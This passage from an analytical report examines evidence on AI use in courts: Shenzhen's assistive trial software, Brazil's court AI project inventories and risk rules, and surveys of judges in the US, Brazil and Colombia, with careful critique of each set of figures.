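The same thing happened in the system's first three months, from July to September 2024. The courts closed 31 per cent more civil and commercial cases than a year earlier, while the number closed per judge rose 48.5 per cent. If both figures are right, the number of judges in the calculation fell by about 12 per cent. According to Liu, many judges were still getting used to the software at the time, so something else probably contributed to the increase.

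More filings would also raise the figure, because a court can only close the cases it has. Courts nationwide took in 10.8 per cent more cases in 2025 and closed 8.9 per cent more, and most of them didn't have Shenzhen's system. If Shenzhen really was handling over 700,000 cases a year before, its total grew by about a tenth at most, hardly more than the national rise in closed cases.

A change in counting may also have raised the total. In 2025 Chinese courts began registering cases before sending them to mediation, whereas previously they had often mediated first and registered only the cases that weren't settled. The Supreme People's Court removed successfully mediated cases from both years before comparing them. It is not clear from Shenzhen's announcement whether its courts did the same. If they didn't, their 2025 total would include mediated cases that were left out of the 2024 total.

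A change in the mix of cases can also raise the average number of cases closed per judge, even if nobody works faster, because a judge can close several standard loan cases in the time that one contested divorce takes. Nationally, loan disputes rose 14 per cent in 2025 and disputes over service contracts 32 per cent, while divorces fell 21.5 per cent. Shenzhen has not published the breakdown needed to correct for this.

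Instead of using a comparison group, the court compares its judges with the average for Guangdong, its province. In 2025 they closed 261 more cases each than that average, which implies a provincial figure of about 483. Shenzhen's judges had already exceeded that figure in 2024, when they closed 495 each. The gap may largely reflect a busy city with many simple commercial disputes, and it can't show what the software added.

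The white paper also reports that the share of rulings that parties appealed fell by 48 per cent, and the share that higher courts changed or sent back fell by 65 per cent. If these figures are right, the appeals data show no sign that faster work lowered the quality of rulings. But the national appeal rate in first-instance civil and commercial cases also fell by 19.5 per cent in 2025, according to the Xinhua report *2025年全国法院审结一审民商事案件653.6万件* (冯, 2026). The white paper attributes part of the gains to other reforms, including better case management and more specialised trial teams. AI probably helped Shenzhen's judges, since drafting and file reading take up a good deal of their time, but the published figures don't show whether it accounts for most of the rise or very little of it.

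The Supreme People's Court has built Shenzhen's functions into the national platform and is trying them in 23 courts in 11 provinces, according to 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), a news item published just before the white paper. Comparing those courts with similar ones still waiting for the functions would test the software much better than a before-and-after figure from one city.

### Limits from above, and who the tools serve

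The 2022 Opinions require humans to decide cases nationwide, however far technology advances. Shenzhen's designers built this rule into the software, which has no button that produces a verdict. In March 2026 Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, told the legislature that courts must develop AI steadily and prudently, that it must remain "assistive", and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

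Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, presented this in *Two Sessions* (2026) as the top court drawing a red line, but the rule was already more than three years old. In the main text of the court's report, the warning is one sentence at the end of a paragraph about moving every court onto the national platform, and the plan for 2026 includes speeding up "digital courts". Zhang's warning was still deliberate. Zhu (2026) notes in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report* that the report incorporated comments from Xi Jinping and other Party leaders on an earlier draft. It looks like settled policy to expand AI's use in courts while leaving judges to make the decisions and take the blame.

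The official reason for expansion is efficiency. Chinese courts took in 37.5 million cases in 2025, and the Supreme People's Court lists having too many cases for too few people among its persistent problems. Liu says judges in China and elsewhere already use commercial chatbots privately, and thinks a court-run system is safer. But some courts in central and western China have lighter caseloads and fewer digital files, and Liu doubts that the computing cost is worth it there.

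Jiangsu's deviation warnings serve internal supervision rather than efficiency. 贾 (2024) describes this purpose openly in *论数字法院*, an article on "digital courts" in a Chinese law journal. In 贾's description, data models would run through every area of a court's work and provide continuous quality review and risk warnings inside the court. 贾 also insists that judges must keep their central position. The Supreme People's Court similarly says that its national platform, which can collect trial data in real time, can shift management from supervising cases afterwards to issuing warnings while they are in progress.

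Chinese judges already work under close supervision. Court leaders personally reviewed 14.2 million cases in 2025, equal to about 39 per cent of the cases that courts closed. Software makes such review easier and extends it to cases that no leader has time to read. This could reduce corruption and arbitrary sentences, which are real problems in a system that punished more than 1,000 court staff last year for abusing their powers over trials and enforcement. It could also make judges reluctant to depart from the usual result even when a case calls for it.

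The same feature can serve both purposes. Shenzhen's system records its own analysis, the points at which the judge made a decision and the operations carried out along the way. The court presents this record as a safeguard that makes responsibility traceable. A court president could also use it to see where a judge departed from the software's suggestion. Shenzhen publishes counts of files read, hearings assisted and documents drafted, but not how often judges reject a draft or their superiors look at the record.

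## Official inventories: Brazil's court AI projects

Brazil's figures on court AI cover the whole country, while China's best figures describe one system in one city. Brazil has this coverage because the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees nearly all Brazilian courts, regularly asks them what AI projects they have. The answers include prototypes and abandoned projects, which courts seldom announce. But the surveys count each project the same way, whether it is a system that hundreds of clerks use every day or an idea that an IT department has just written down.

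### Why Brazil started early

At the end of March 2024, Brazilian courts had 82.7 million pending cases, about two for every five inhabitants, and new filings keep rising. Coelho (2025) reports this figure in *O Sistema Victor e a Abertura Institucional do Supremo Tribunal Federal* and attributes the backlog partly to the low cost of suing, since litigants pay no court fees in almost half of cases. Many cases also repeat the same dispute with different parties, which suits software that learns from examples.

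A 2006 law also made case files easier for software to use by allowing courts to run cases entirely on computers, years before most countries did so. The CNJ, created by a constitutional amendment in 2004, could coordinate the work because its rules bind every court except the Supreme Court. In 2022, for example, it made a platform called Codex the official tool for extracting data from electronic cases. By 2020, 47 courts already used AI in some way, according to Salomão, Tauk and colleagues (2023), in *Inteligência Artificial*.

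### VICTOR at the Supreme Court

The best known of these tools is VICTOR, which sorts appeals by theme for the Supreme Court. The court hears an appeal on a constitutional point only if the point matters beyond the two parties. Each point that passes this test gets a numbered theme, and there are now more than a thousand. Once the court rules on a theme, it can send later appeals on the same point back to the lower courts, which apply the ruling. Someone has to read each new appeal and decide whether it fits an existing theme. The court began building VICTOR with the University of Brasília in late 2017 to help with this.

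Many appeals arrive as scanned images, so VICTOR first converts them into text. It then finds where each document begins and ends, because some lower courts send the whole file as a single volume. It picks out the five most important kinds of document, such as the appeal itself and the judgment under appeal, and suggests one or more themes. The process takes about five seconds. VICTOR does not draft anything. Salomão and colleagues, who visited the court in 2022, report that it was trained on 22,000 appeals from 2014 to 2017 and covered the 27 most frequent themes.

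VICTOR was still in use in June 2025, when the court answered eleven written questions from Coelho. The court described the system as fully deployed and said the university no longer worked on it. VICTOR's accuracy varied by theme and was about 90 per cent for the most common ones. It automatically stopped making suggestions for rare themes.

The court did not define that 90 per cent. It could be precision, the share of VICTOR's suggestions that are correct, or recall, the share of appeals belonging to a theme that VICTOR finds. If VICTOR suggested a theme for 100 appeals and got 90 right, but missed another 90 that belonged to a theme, its precision would be 90 per cent and its recall 50 per cent. Its F1 score, which combines the two and which the court has used to test VICTOR, would be 64 per cent.

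Staff check every suggestion VICTOR makes, so a wrong one need not harm anyone. In 2022 the court could not yet measure any relevant gain in productivity, because staff reviewed VICTOR's suggestions as carefully as they reviewed appeals it had not processed. Coelho concludes that the system has made the court significantly more efficient, but the court's answers contain no figure for time saved. The court publishes no performance report on VICTOR, on the grounds that it only makes suggestions. Coelho objects that if the court matches an appeal to the wrong theme, the party cannot tell whether the software was involved.

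The Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for most non-constitutional questions, reports a much larger effect from Athos, a tool it introduced in 2019. Athos turns each document into a list of 300 numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in 300-dimensional space. Documents on similar subjects get arrows that point in similar directions, even if their wording differs. To compare two documents, the software calculates the cosine of the angle between their arrows a and b, (a·b) / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point the same way. It can then group appeals that raise the same issue without a preset number of groups.

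The court says that finding repetitive appeals now takes 6 people instead of 32, and that they do it better. Salomão, who led the study that repeats these figures, is a judge there. The unit that built Athos said the effects were hard to measure because that would mean auditing other departments. A large saving in staff time is still plausible, because an employee can check a group of near-identical appeals together, whereas VICTOR's suggestions have to be checked one appeal at a time.

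### Sinapses and MARIA

The CNJ wanted courts to share tools instead of each building its own. The state court of Rondônia, in the Amazon, had developed a platform called Sinapses, and the CNJ adapted it for national use under a 2018 agreement. In 2020, Resolution 332, the council's first set of rules on AI, made Sinapses the national platform for storing, training, distributing and auditing AI models. A court that had trained a classifier could put it on Sinapses for other courts to use.

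Sharing has been limited. The September 2022 list of models on Sinapses had 38 entries, 21 of them from Rondônia. Janus, a tool for electoral courts, had four entries, each under a different court, and two of those courts had not started work on it.

Use of the platform then declined. CNJ's *Pesquisa Uso de Inteligência Artificial (IA) no Poder Judiciário* (2024) reports that the number of projects Sinapses hosted fell from 42 in 2022 to 37 in 2023, and notes a tendency towards disuse. Courts rated Sinapses 8.06 out of 10 in 2022, 6.41 in 2023 and 6.01 in 2024. CNJ's *Pesquisa Inteligência Artificial no Judiciário 2024* (2025) found that 81 per cent of the 98 projects courts developed in 2024 had no connection to the platform. Lack of training explains some of the dissatisfaction, since in 2023 teams that had taken a course on Sinapses gave it 7.24 and the others 5.24. Technology probably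 explains more, because Sinapses helps courts train their own models, and a court that rents a large language model from Google or OpenAI has little to train.

The Supreme Court introduced its own generative tool, MARIA, in December 2024. At first it had three tasks: summarising a justice's opinion as a headnote, drafting the account of the case that opens a ruling, and making a first analysis of complaints that another court has disregarded a Supreme Court decision. Headnotes involve MARIA least in judging, since the opinion already exists, while the analysis of complaints involves it more because it comes before the justice has decided anything.

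### What the council counted

MARIA and VICTOR do not appear in CNJ's latest inventory, *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional*, which covers only state, federal and labour courts. The inventory accompanies CNJ's survey of the courts, *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), for which the council collected answers between 6 and 18 November 2025.

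| Survey | Courts and councils that replied | AI projects | Of these, in regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 88 | 111 | 63 |
| 2023 | 94 | 140 | 63 |
| 2024 | 92 | 178 | 102 |
| 2025 | 51 | 157 | 92 |

The number of AI projects in Brazil's courts rose by 26 per cent between 2022 and 2023, but the number in regular use stayed the same. That changed in 2024, when 102 of the 178 projects were in use.

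The apparent decline in 2025 comes from the inventory's narrower coverage. It leaves out the electoral courts, superior courts and councils, which had 23, 13 and 2 projects in 2023. The three branches it does cover went from 102 projects in 2023 to 157 in 2025, an increase of 54 per cent. State courts account for nearly all of the increase, going from 68 to 117, while federal courts went from 14 to 11.

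The 157 projects belong to 43 courts. Eighty-two use generative AI, and another 17 combine it with predictive AI. The CNJ classed 52 as direct support for judges' work on cases, which includes drafting rulings, analysing pleadings and identifying the points in dispute. Another 39 automate the handling of cases, for example by sorting petitions or transcribing hearings, and 26 support court administration. Summarising text is the most common task, with 69 projects.

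### Do the counts add up?

The 2025 inventory gives the year each project began, so its figures can be checked against those in the earlier surveys. If the earlier surveys were right and most projects lasted, the figures should roughly match.

| Year | New projects, according to the 2024 survey | Projects begun that year, according to the 2025 inventory |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 85 | 5 |
| 2023 | 110 (estimate) | 13 |
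| 2024 | 98 | 61 |

The counts differ widely, most of all for 2023. Coverage explains part of the gap. About 27 per cent of the projects in the 2023 survey belonged to branches that the 2025 inventory leaves out, and excluding them would reduce the survey's 110 projects to about 80. Some courts within the covered branches also didn't reply in 2025, including two of the 27 state courts. One of those two, Pernambuco's, had a classifier called Elis that was marked as in use on the 2022 Sinapses list.

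Courts also abandon projects. The 2024 survey received updates on 92 of the 140 projects that existed in 2023, and courts had dropped 12 of those 92, or 13 per cent. None of the 12 had been in regular use the year before, so the risk seems to lie mostly between prototype and deployment. If courts kept dropping 13 per cent a year, about 60 of the 80 projects would have survived until 2025. The true rate may be higher, because the survey received no update on the other 48 projects. If courts had dropped all of those too, the share would be 43 per cent.

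The estimate of 110 is probably too high. The CNJ calculated it by comparing answers to different surveys, and acknowledges that the earlier ones didn't clearly separate new projects from old. If 110 of the 140 projects in 2023 were new, only 30 of the 111 from 2022 remained. A loss of 81 projects in one year is hard to reconcile with the loss of 12 of 92 the year after. Some of the "new" projects were probably old ones under another name.

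Courts also differ in what they count as a project. Rondônia's 21 entries on the 2022 Sinapses list included separate models for identifying a case's class, its subject and whether it was an initial petition. Rondônia replied to the 2025 survey but was not among the eleven courts with the most projects, the last of which had five. It may well have grouped several models into one project. Courts have also rebuilt older tools around language models. In 37 per cent of the 2024 answers on this point, the number of projects had not fallen but several had been redesigned for generative AI. A redesigned tool may have entered the 2025 inventory with a new starting date.

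These problems matter for the inventory's main conclusion, that adoption sped up sharply in 2024 and 2025. The CNJ reports that 81.5 per cent of projects (128) began in those two years, although its summary mistakenly gives the number as 157. But a list of current projects favours recent ones, because older projects have had more time to fail, merge or change their names. Counts made at the time show no such jump, with 85 new projects in 2022, an estimated 110 in 2023 and 98 in 2024. The kind of project has clearly changed, since most are now generative.

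The same bias affects the claim that the projects are sustainable, which rests on courts reporting only one as discontinued. That one was a prototype in Rio de Janeiro, and the court moved its functions into Assis, its main assistant for judges. A survey that asks courts to list their current projects will collect little information about the ones they have abandoned.

### How little the courts measure

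Brazil's 92 projects in regular use meet the definition of deployment, so they are better evidence than most press reports. But the inventory doesn't give user numbers for any of them. IT staff filled in 78 per cent of the forms in the court survey, and they know more about whether a system is running than about whether judges trust it.

Only 13 of the 157 projects have public performance reports. Another 53 have reports for internal use, 21 are preparing them and 70 have none. Forty-eight projects have no formal metrics, and only 32 have metrics that someone tracks regularly. Since 92 projects are in regular use, courts regularly track the performance of at most 35% of the tools they rely on. Two projects have an algorithmic impact assessment, which examines whom a system might harm and how.

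This is partly because many projects are new, and courts were still developing metrics for 44 of the 157. But it means the inventories can't show whether the tools work. Brazil's better evidence on effects comes from a field trial in Fortaleza.

The inventories also miss most personal use, since a judge's own chatbot account is not a court project. The 2024 survey reported that 45.8 per cent of courts and councils used generative AI. That percentage matches 54 of the 118 forms the council received, not a share of the 92 bodies that sent them, and one body sent nine forms. It is better read as "nearly half" than as an exact share. Among those that used generative AI, 57.6 per cent of the answers about licences described staff using accounts opened with a personal email address, more than half of them paid for by the staff themselves. Yet respondents named the privacy of the parties as one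 of their main ethical concerns.

By November 2025, 55 per cent of courts said they had bought institutional licences, and 24 per cent still reported the use of personal accounts. The questions weren't identical, but the difference is large enough to suggest that courts have begun to control this use. Even so, 45 per cent had no formal guidance on personal use. Google's Gemini was the most common model, in 24 of the 51 courts, followed by OpenAI's GPT models in 21.

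### What holds projects back

Courts could name up to three obstacles for each project in the 2025 inventory.

| Obstacle | Projects |
|---|---|
| Technical limits or infrastructure | 60 |
| Quality or availability of data | 60 |
| Shortage of specialist staff | 49 |
| Connecting to existing systems | 43 |
| Resistance from users | 39 |
| Security and privacy | 35 |
| Budget | 33 |
| Explaining the AI's results | 21 |

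Most of these are shortages of money, skill or equipment. Concerns specific to judging, such as whether anyone can explain the software's results, rank lower. In the 2023 survey, courts without any AI project likewise mentioned a lack of specialist staff 29 times and a lack of confidence in AI's results only 3 times. This suggests that Brazilian courts hold back mainly because they can't build the tools, and much less because they think AI doesn't belong in court.

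But the respondents' jobs may have shaped that answer. IT departments see servers and data problems directly, while they hear of judges' doubts only as "resistance from users". A judge may resist a tool out of habit or because it makes mistakes, and the survey doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Respondents to the court survey did rate errors and hallucinations as a very high concern.

The shortage of good data is surprising, since Brazil has so many electronic files and a national platform, Codex, for extracting data from them. But only 29 of the 157 projects use Codex. Most courts train and run their tools on their own records, which may explain why the tools transfer poorly between courts. Only 2 projects have passed the council's review for its national portfolio. Courts have not submitted 74 of the others and do not plan to.

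### Resolution 615 and its risk classes

In March 2025 the CNJ replaced its 2020 rules with Resolution 615, which sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some, including systems whose results a human can't review and systems that predict crime or reoffending from a person's traits when the prediction is used to justify a decision. The second ban seems to exclude the risk scores that criminal courts use in some other countries.

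High-risk systems are allowed under closer supervision. They include tools that weigh evidence, interpret facts as crimes or draw conclusions about how the law applies to a case. Low-risk systems sort cases, transcribe hearings or remove names from documents. Tools that draft text for rulings also count as low-risk if the judge supervises the work and settles the final version.

The court that develops or buys a tool decides its risk class. By November 2025, courts had classed 108 projects as low-risk and 6 as high-risk, and had not yet assessed 40. For two more, the respondent didn't know the class. The remaining project was listed as medium-risk, a class the resolution doesn't contain, so at least one court may not have applied the rules closely.

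The 108 projects classed as low-risk may still include tools that help with rulings, because the resolution puts most drafting in that class by definition. A third of all projects directly support judges' work on cases. Courts also have a reason to choose the low-risk class, since it brings fewer duties. For example, the resolution requires an impact assessment for high-risk systems. The whole inventory has only two, so at least four of the six high-risk projects lack one.

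Language models make the risk classes harder to apply because the court classifies a tool once, before it knows what judges will ask. A judge can ask the same assistant to summarise the pleadings, which is low-risk, or to say whether the customer in a dispute over loose tiles owes the builder anything, which is the kind of conclusion the resolution treats as high-risk.

Logs could fill that gap. The resolution lets judges choose whether to mention in a ruling that generative AI helped write it, but requires the court's system to record the fact automatically. Of the 51 courts in the survey, 16 had such a record, 4 were building one and 13 had none. The other 18 said the question didn't apply to them. Fourteen courts regularly produce statistics on how their staff use AI tools, but the council's national reports include none of those figures.

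## Surveys of judges: who uses AI, how often and for what

Lists of court AI projects leave out judges who use ChatGPT on a home laptop, and courts that log their staff's use of AI rarely publish the results. Surveys can fill part of this gap by asking judges directly. Their headline figures for AI use range from about 10 per cent to more than 60 per cent, partly because researchers asked different people different questions, and partly because most judges who receive a survey don't answer it.

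### A random sample of US federal judges

The figure of more than 60 per cent of responding federal judges comes from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), a study led from Northwestern University. The researchers listed 1,738 active judges in four groups: bankruptcy judges, magistrate judges (who assist the trial courts), district judges (who run those courts) and appeal judges. They picked about 29 per cent of each group at random, 502 judges in all, and emailed them a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025. After three reminders, 112 judges had replied (22.3 per cent).

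The questionnaire listed twelve AI tools, and judges marked how often they used each one at work. Six judges used at least one tool daily, 19 weekly, 22 monthly and 22 rarely, while 43 (38.4 per cent) never used any. So 69 judges (61.6 per cent) had used AI in their judicial work, but only 25, about 22 per cent of all who replied, used it at least weekly. The headline of Northwestern Engineering's announcement, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), is based on the 61.6 per cent figure. It fairly describes how many judges had used AI, but not how often they used it.

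Even the 61.6 per cent may be a little high. A later question asked what judges used AI for, and 56 of the 110 who answered ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen of those 56 had earlier reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly. They may have thought that occasional use didn't count, or answered carelessly. If all 15 were non-users, the share would fall to 48 per cent. The researchers also chose not to define AI. One judge asked whether text prediction counted, and another listed a program that checks citations.

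Judges preferred AI built for lawyers. The AI research functions of Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, had been used by 38.4 per cent, and ChatGPT by 28.6 per cent. The gap was proportionally wider among daily users. According to the legal technology site LawNext, 5.4 per cent used a legal product every day and 0.9 per cent a general chatbot. Jaitley and colleagues attribute the preference to familiar suppliers and perceived reliability. Permission probably matters too, because some judges who formally prohibit AI in their chambers make an exception for Westlaw.

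### From legal research to decisions

Legal research was the most common use, at 30 per cent of judges, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5 per cent. Judges were more willing to use AI for writing that had no legal effect, with 7.3 per cent using it to draft letters, emails or articles. For documents filed in a case, such as orders and opinions, 1.8 per cent used it to draft and 2.7 per cent to edit.

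Five judges (4.5 per cent) said they used AI to "inform decisions" and two (1.8 per cent) to "make decisions". The judges weren't asked which decisions, so the two might have meant a ruling or a hearing date. Two judges are also too few to support an estimate. Even if those who replied were typical of all 1,738 judges, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 6.4 per cent, or 4 to 111 judges.

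The researchers also report that twelve judges (10.9 per cent) use AI for "decision making". This broader category includes preparing questions for a hearing, which Shenzhen's system also does. At most seven of the twelve ticked "inform" or "make", so at least five are counted only because they use AI to prepare questions. The figure therefore doesn't show that one federal judge in ten lets AI help decide cases.

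Legal research with AI can affect a judge's decision, because the choice of precedents can settle a case. One judge asks AI only broad, open-ended questions, to help find the right precedents. How much the tool contributes depends on whether the judge then searches independently.

Judges also set AI rules for their staff. A third permitted AI in their chambers, 20.4 per cent formally prohibited it, 17.6 per cent discouraged it and 24.1 per cent had no official policy. These labels only loosely describe what judges allowed. One judge who "permitted and encouraged" AI did not let it write any part of an order or opinion, and another who "formally prohibited" it was happy for staff to use it for a birthday poem.

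Outside work, 38 per cent of judges used AI daily or weekly, compared with 22 per cent in their judicial work. Use in the two settings was moderately associated (Cramér's V of 0.355, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Judges who are comfortable with AI at home may start using it at work, or some judges may simply like new technology. The gap between home and work suggests that much of judges' caution about AI is specific to their judicial work. One judge would ask AI about a football team's line-up but wrote, "I won't go anywhere near it for deciding cases".

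### The 390 judges who did not answer

Random selection stops researchers from choosing only enthusiasts, but the results can still be skewed if enthusiasts are more likely to reply. Of the 502 judges in the sample, 69 are known to use AI and 390 didn't reply. The share of the sample that uses AI could therefore be anywhere from 14 per cent, if none of those 390 use it, to 91 per cent, if all of them do.

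| Assumption about the 390 | Have used AI at work | Use it daily or weekly |
|---|---|---|
| None of them does | 14% | 5% |
| They are half as likely to as those who replied | 38% | 14% |
| They are as likely to as those who replied | 62% | 22% |
| All of them do | 91% | 83% |

Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of 9 points either way. That margin covers only random sampling error, and it is valid only if the 112 judges were a random sample of all judges, which is the assumption in the third row.

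A milder assumption is that judges who didn't reply resemble those in their own group who did. A third of the bankruptcy judges replied, but only 12 per cent of the appeal judges did. Weighting each group by its real size to correct for this puts the share of judges who use AI at 63 per cent. That figure depends partly on only six appeal judges, all of whom reported some use, and without the appeal courts it is 59 per cent. The mix of judges therefore makes little difference, but the estimate could still be wrong if users and non-users within each group replied at different rates.

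The 62 per cent figure for AI use could be too high or too low. Four judges sent an email saying that they didn't use AI and answered nothing else. Other non-users may well have deleted the invitation as irrelevant, which would make the figure too high. But several judges mentioned recent news of rulings that contained AI errors, and judges who used AI quietly had reason to avoid even a confidential survey about it, which would make the figure too low. The first effect seems more likely to be larger, since ignoring an email takes no motive, but the data don't prove it.

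For most of the sampled judges to have used AI at work, at least 183 of the 390 who did not reply, or 47 per cent, must have used it. That is plausible, since the rate among those who replied was well above this. For most to use it weekly, at least 227 of the 390, or 58 per cent, must do so, compared with 22 per cent of those who replied. That is very unlikely, so almost certainly only a minority of federal judges used AI weekly in December 2025.

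Researchers could narrow the range further without a new survey. Judges who answered only after the last reminder probably resemble those who never answered, so a difference between early and late replies would suggest the direction of the error. Telephoning a few dozen randomly chosen non-respondents would be better.

### Larger surveys, lower response rates

In May and June 2024, Brazil's National Council of Justice sent a questionnaire to every judge and court employee in the country. *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) reports that 1,681 judges replied, 9.1 per cent of the total. In the council's study, Maranhão (2024) reports that about half of all respondents had tried generative AI, though not necessarily for court work, and that most of them seldom used it. According to *Artificial Intelligence In Brazilian Courts*, by Depieri and Meier, 27 per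 cent of judges and 31.4 per cent of staff had used it professionally.

They don't say whether these are shares of everyone who replied. Even if they are, the known users are only about 2.5 per cent of Brazil's judges. Without assumptions about the judges who didn't reply, the true share could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 93 per cent. The 112 American replies are better evidence about American judges than the 1,681 Brazilian replies are about Brazilian judges.

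Colombia's Superior Council of the Judiciary, which governs the courts, surveyed its whole workforce in July 2024. Just over 8 per cent of staff (3,152 people) replied, and 29 per cent of them had used an AI tool to make their work easier or faster. Gutiérrez and Peralta surveyed people who had volunteered for a 50-hour course on AI, mostly court staff rather than judges. Before the course 26 per cent had used generative AI for work, and afterwards 44 per cent had. They suggest that the course led many people to try these tools at work for the first time.

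Missing replies weaken that conclusion too. The first survey had 1,391 respondents and the second only 824. The share who reported using AI rose from 26 to 44 per cent, but the number barely changed, from about 362 people to about 363, so the rise could come entirely from non-users skipping the second survey. That would be an extreme coincidence, and a long course on AI very probably did prompt some people to try it. But the researchers couldn't match each person's answers across the two surveys, so the size of the effect is unknown.

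Age made little difference. Older course participants felt less familiar with AI, yet before the course 10 per cent of those aged 56 to 65 used it daily for work, against 4 per cent of those aged 26 to 35. More than 80 per cent of users relied on free versions. Searching for case law was the most common use of chatbots, at 59 per cent, even though Maranhão considers generative AI unsuitable for searching because of its errors.

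The widely quoted figure of 44 per cent is the share of respondents who had used AI for work in a UNESCO survey at the end of 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. The survey went to UNESCO's network of legal professionals, so it covered only people already in touch with the organisation. It drew 563 replies from 96 countries, about six per country, and the respondents included prosecutors, lawyers and researchers as well as judges. Half of those who had used AI for work had done so only once or did so only monthly, which leaves about 22 per cent of respondents as more regular users. Only 9 per cent reported any guidance from their institution.

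Later writers have presented the result as stronger or more recent than it was. *Artificial intelligence and access to justice in fragile and conflict-affected situations* (2026), from DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on security and justice reform, puts the share "actively using ChatGPT" at 44 per cent. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) writes that 44 per cent "already use AI tools in their work". The original question covered any AI tool, and some of the 44 per cent had used one only once.

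### Courts and the people who work in them

Most American judges work in state courts, which the Northwestern study left out. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations and Technology* (2025) surveyed 443 judges and staff of state, county and municipal courts in spring 2025. Seventeen per cent said their court was using generative AI, and another 17 per cent expected it to start within a year. Seventy per cent said their court did not allow staff to use AI tools for court business, and 75 per cent said it had offered no AI training.

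These answers are about courts, but many people in a court may use AI tools even if the court itself has not adopted any. The following year's edition, Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), covers both individual and institutional use. The vast majority of its 116 respondents already used AI at work in some way, mostly public chatbots such as ChatGPT, while just over 10 per cent said their court had built AI into its operations. About half of the judges and law clerks used AI for legal research.

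The drop from 17 to just over 10 per cent does not show that courts gave up AI, because "using" generative AI is a looser description than building AI into operations, and the second survey had about a quarter as many respondents. Neither edition describes a random sample, and Thomson Reuters sells Westlaw and other AI products to courts, so it benefits if courts think they are behind.

A third American source, the National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI*, can't show how common AI use is among judges, because its interviewers looked for early adopters. They spoke with 13 state and federal judges from ten states for an hour each in October and November 2025, and all 13 used generative AI. But Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* opens by reporting that every judge in "a recent survey" used it, and mentions early adopters only afterwards.

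The judges interviewed valued AI most for saving time on administrative work, such as planning training events and drafting speeches. Some also used it to summarise long filings or help with written work. All of them insisted that a judge must make the final decision. They were among the country's keenest users of AI, so their agreement is some evidence that support for this rule extends beyond sceptics, though judges would be unlikely to tell an interviewer otherwise.

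### Why the figures differ

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as a yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, late 2023 | 563 legal professionals, 96 countries | Had used AI for work | 44% |
| Depieri and Meier, on Brazil's 2024 survey | 1,681 judges | Had used generative AI professionally | 27% |
| Gutiérrez and Peralta, on Colombia's July 2024 survey | 3,152 judges and staff | Had used an AI tool to help with work | 29% |
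| Thomson Reuters Institute, spring 2025 | 443 state and local judges and staff | Their court uses generative AI | 17% |
| Jaitley and colleagues, December 2025 | 112 US federal judges | Had used a listed AI tool at work | 62% |
| Jaitley and colleagues, December 2025 | The same judges | Use one daily or weekly | 22% |
| Thomson Reuters Institute, 2026 | 116 state and local judges and staff | Their court has built AI into its operations | Just over 10% |

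The wording of a survey question can affect the result as much as the country or the year. Among the same American judges, 62 per cent reported any use of AI, 22 per cent reported weekly use and 2 per cent reported using it to make decisions. The unit also matters, since CEPEJ's figure of 46 per cent is a share of states, not judges.

Use has almost certainly grown since 2023, but these surveys can't show how fast. The two most comparable are UNESCO's and Gutiérrez and Peralta's, whose course questionnaires were modelled on UNESCO's, but one went to an international network and the other to volunteers for a course in Colombia. Measuring a trend would require putting the same questions to a new random sample from the same population of judges, and the Northwestern questionnaire could be reused for that. Practice may already have changed since judges answered it in December 2025. By March 2026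 federal judges were exploring AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and hearing questions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). One magistrate judge, Anthony Porcelli, had used a tool during a hearing to research a point that came up.

### What judges don't know or won't say

Law clerks do much of the research and drafting in an American judge's chambers, but the Northwestern researchers relied on judges to report what their clerks did. The judges reported that someone else used AI for legal research in 39.8 per cent of chambers, and that nobody else used it at all in 45 per cent. Some judges wrote that they didn't know. One clerk, after finishing a memo, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question, and ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. The judge learned of this only because the clerk mentioned it.

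Brazil's survey is a reason to doubt the 45 per cent figure. Most respondents there said they did not tell colleagues or superiors when they used generative AI, and they were often unsure whether it was lawful. American clerks may be just as discreet, particularly those who work for the judge who wrote that anyone caught using AI would probably lose their job. Clerks therefore probably use AI more than judges report, but nobody can say how much more without asking the clerks.

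Questionnaires can also miss some of the ways AI reaches judges. One judge used no AI tools but received research from a spouse who did. Google now puts an AI-written answer above its search results, and some judges counted reading it as using AI, while others may not have thought of it.

Survey answers about checking a chatbot's output deserve the most doubt, because respondents know which answer is right. In Colombia, 4 per cent of participants in a 50-hour course on responsible AI use said at the start that they used a chatbot's answers without any verification or correction, and 1 per cent said so at the end. The Stimson Center's *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems* gives 6 per cent, in figures that appear to be UNESCO's. The course participants may have become more careful, or they may have learned what to say. Chat logs, which researchers have collected in at least one field trial,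 record what people asked but can't show whether a judge read the cited ruling before signing.

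## Published judgments: judges who consulted chatbots in Colombia and India

A published ruling can show the exact question a judge typed into a chatbot, the answer, and what the judge did with it, which a survey of judges cannot. In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, a judge in Colombia and a judge in India each quoted the chatbot in a ruling. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the Colombian ruling and ordered national guidelines. In India, one state's high court later barred its local judges from using AI to decide cases.

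### Four questions in Cartagena

On 30 January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a labour judge in Cartagena, Colombia, decided an appeal about a young boy with autism. The case was a tutela, a fast Colombian procedure that lets anyone ask a judge to protect a fundamental right. The boy's mother, a single parent without steady work, wanted his health insurer to waive its fees for his therapies and pay for his transport to them. A lower court had ordered both in December 2022. The insurer appealed, arguing that his diagnosis did not put him in a group exempt from fees. *ChatGPT in Colombian Courts* (2023), an early commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, calls the case relatively simple.

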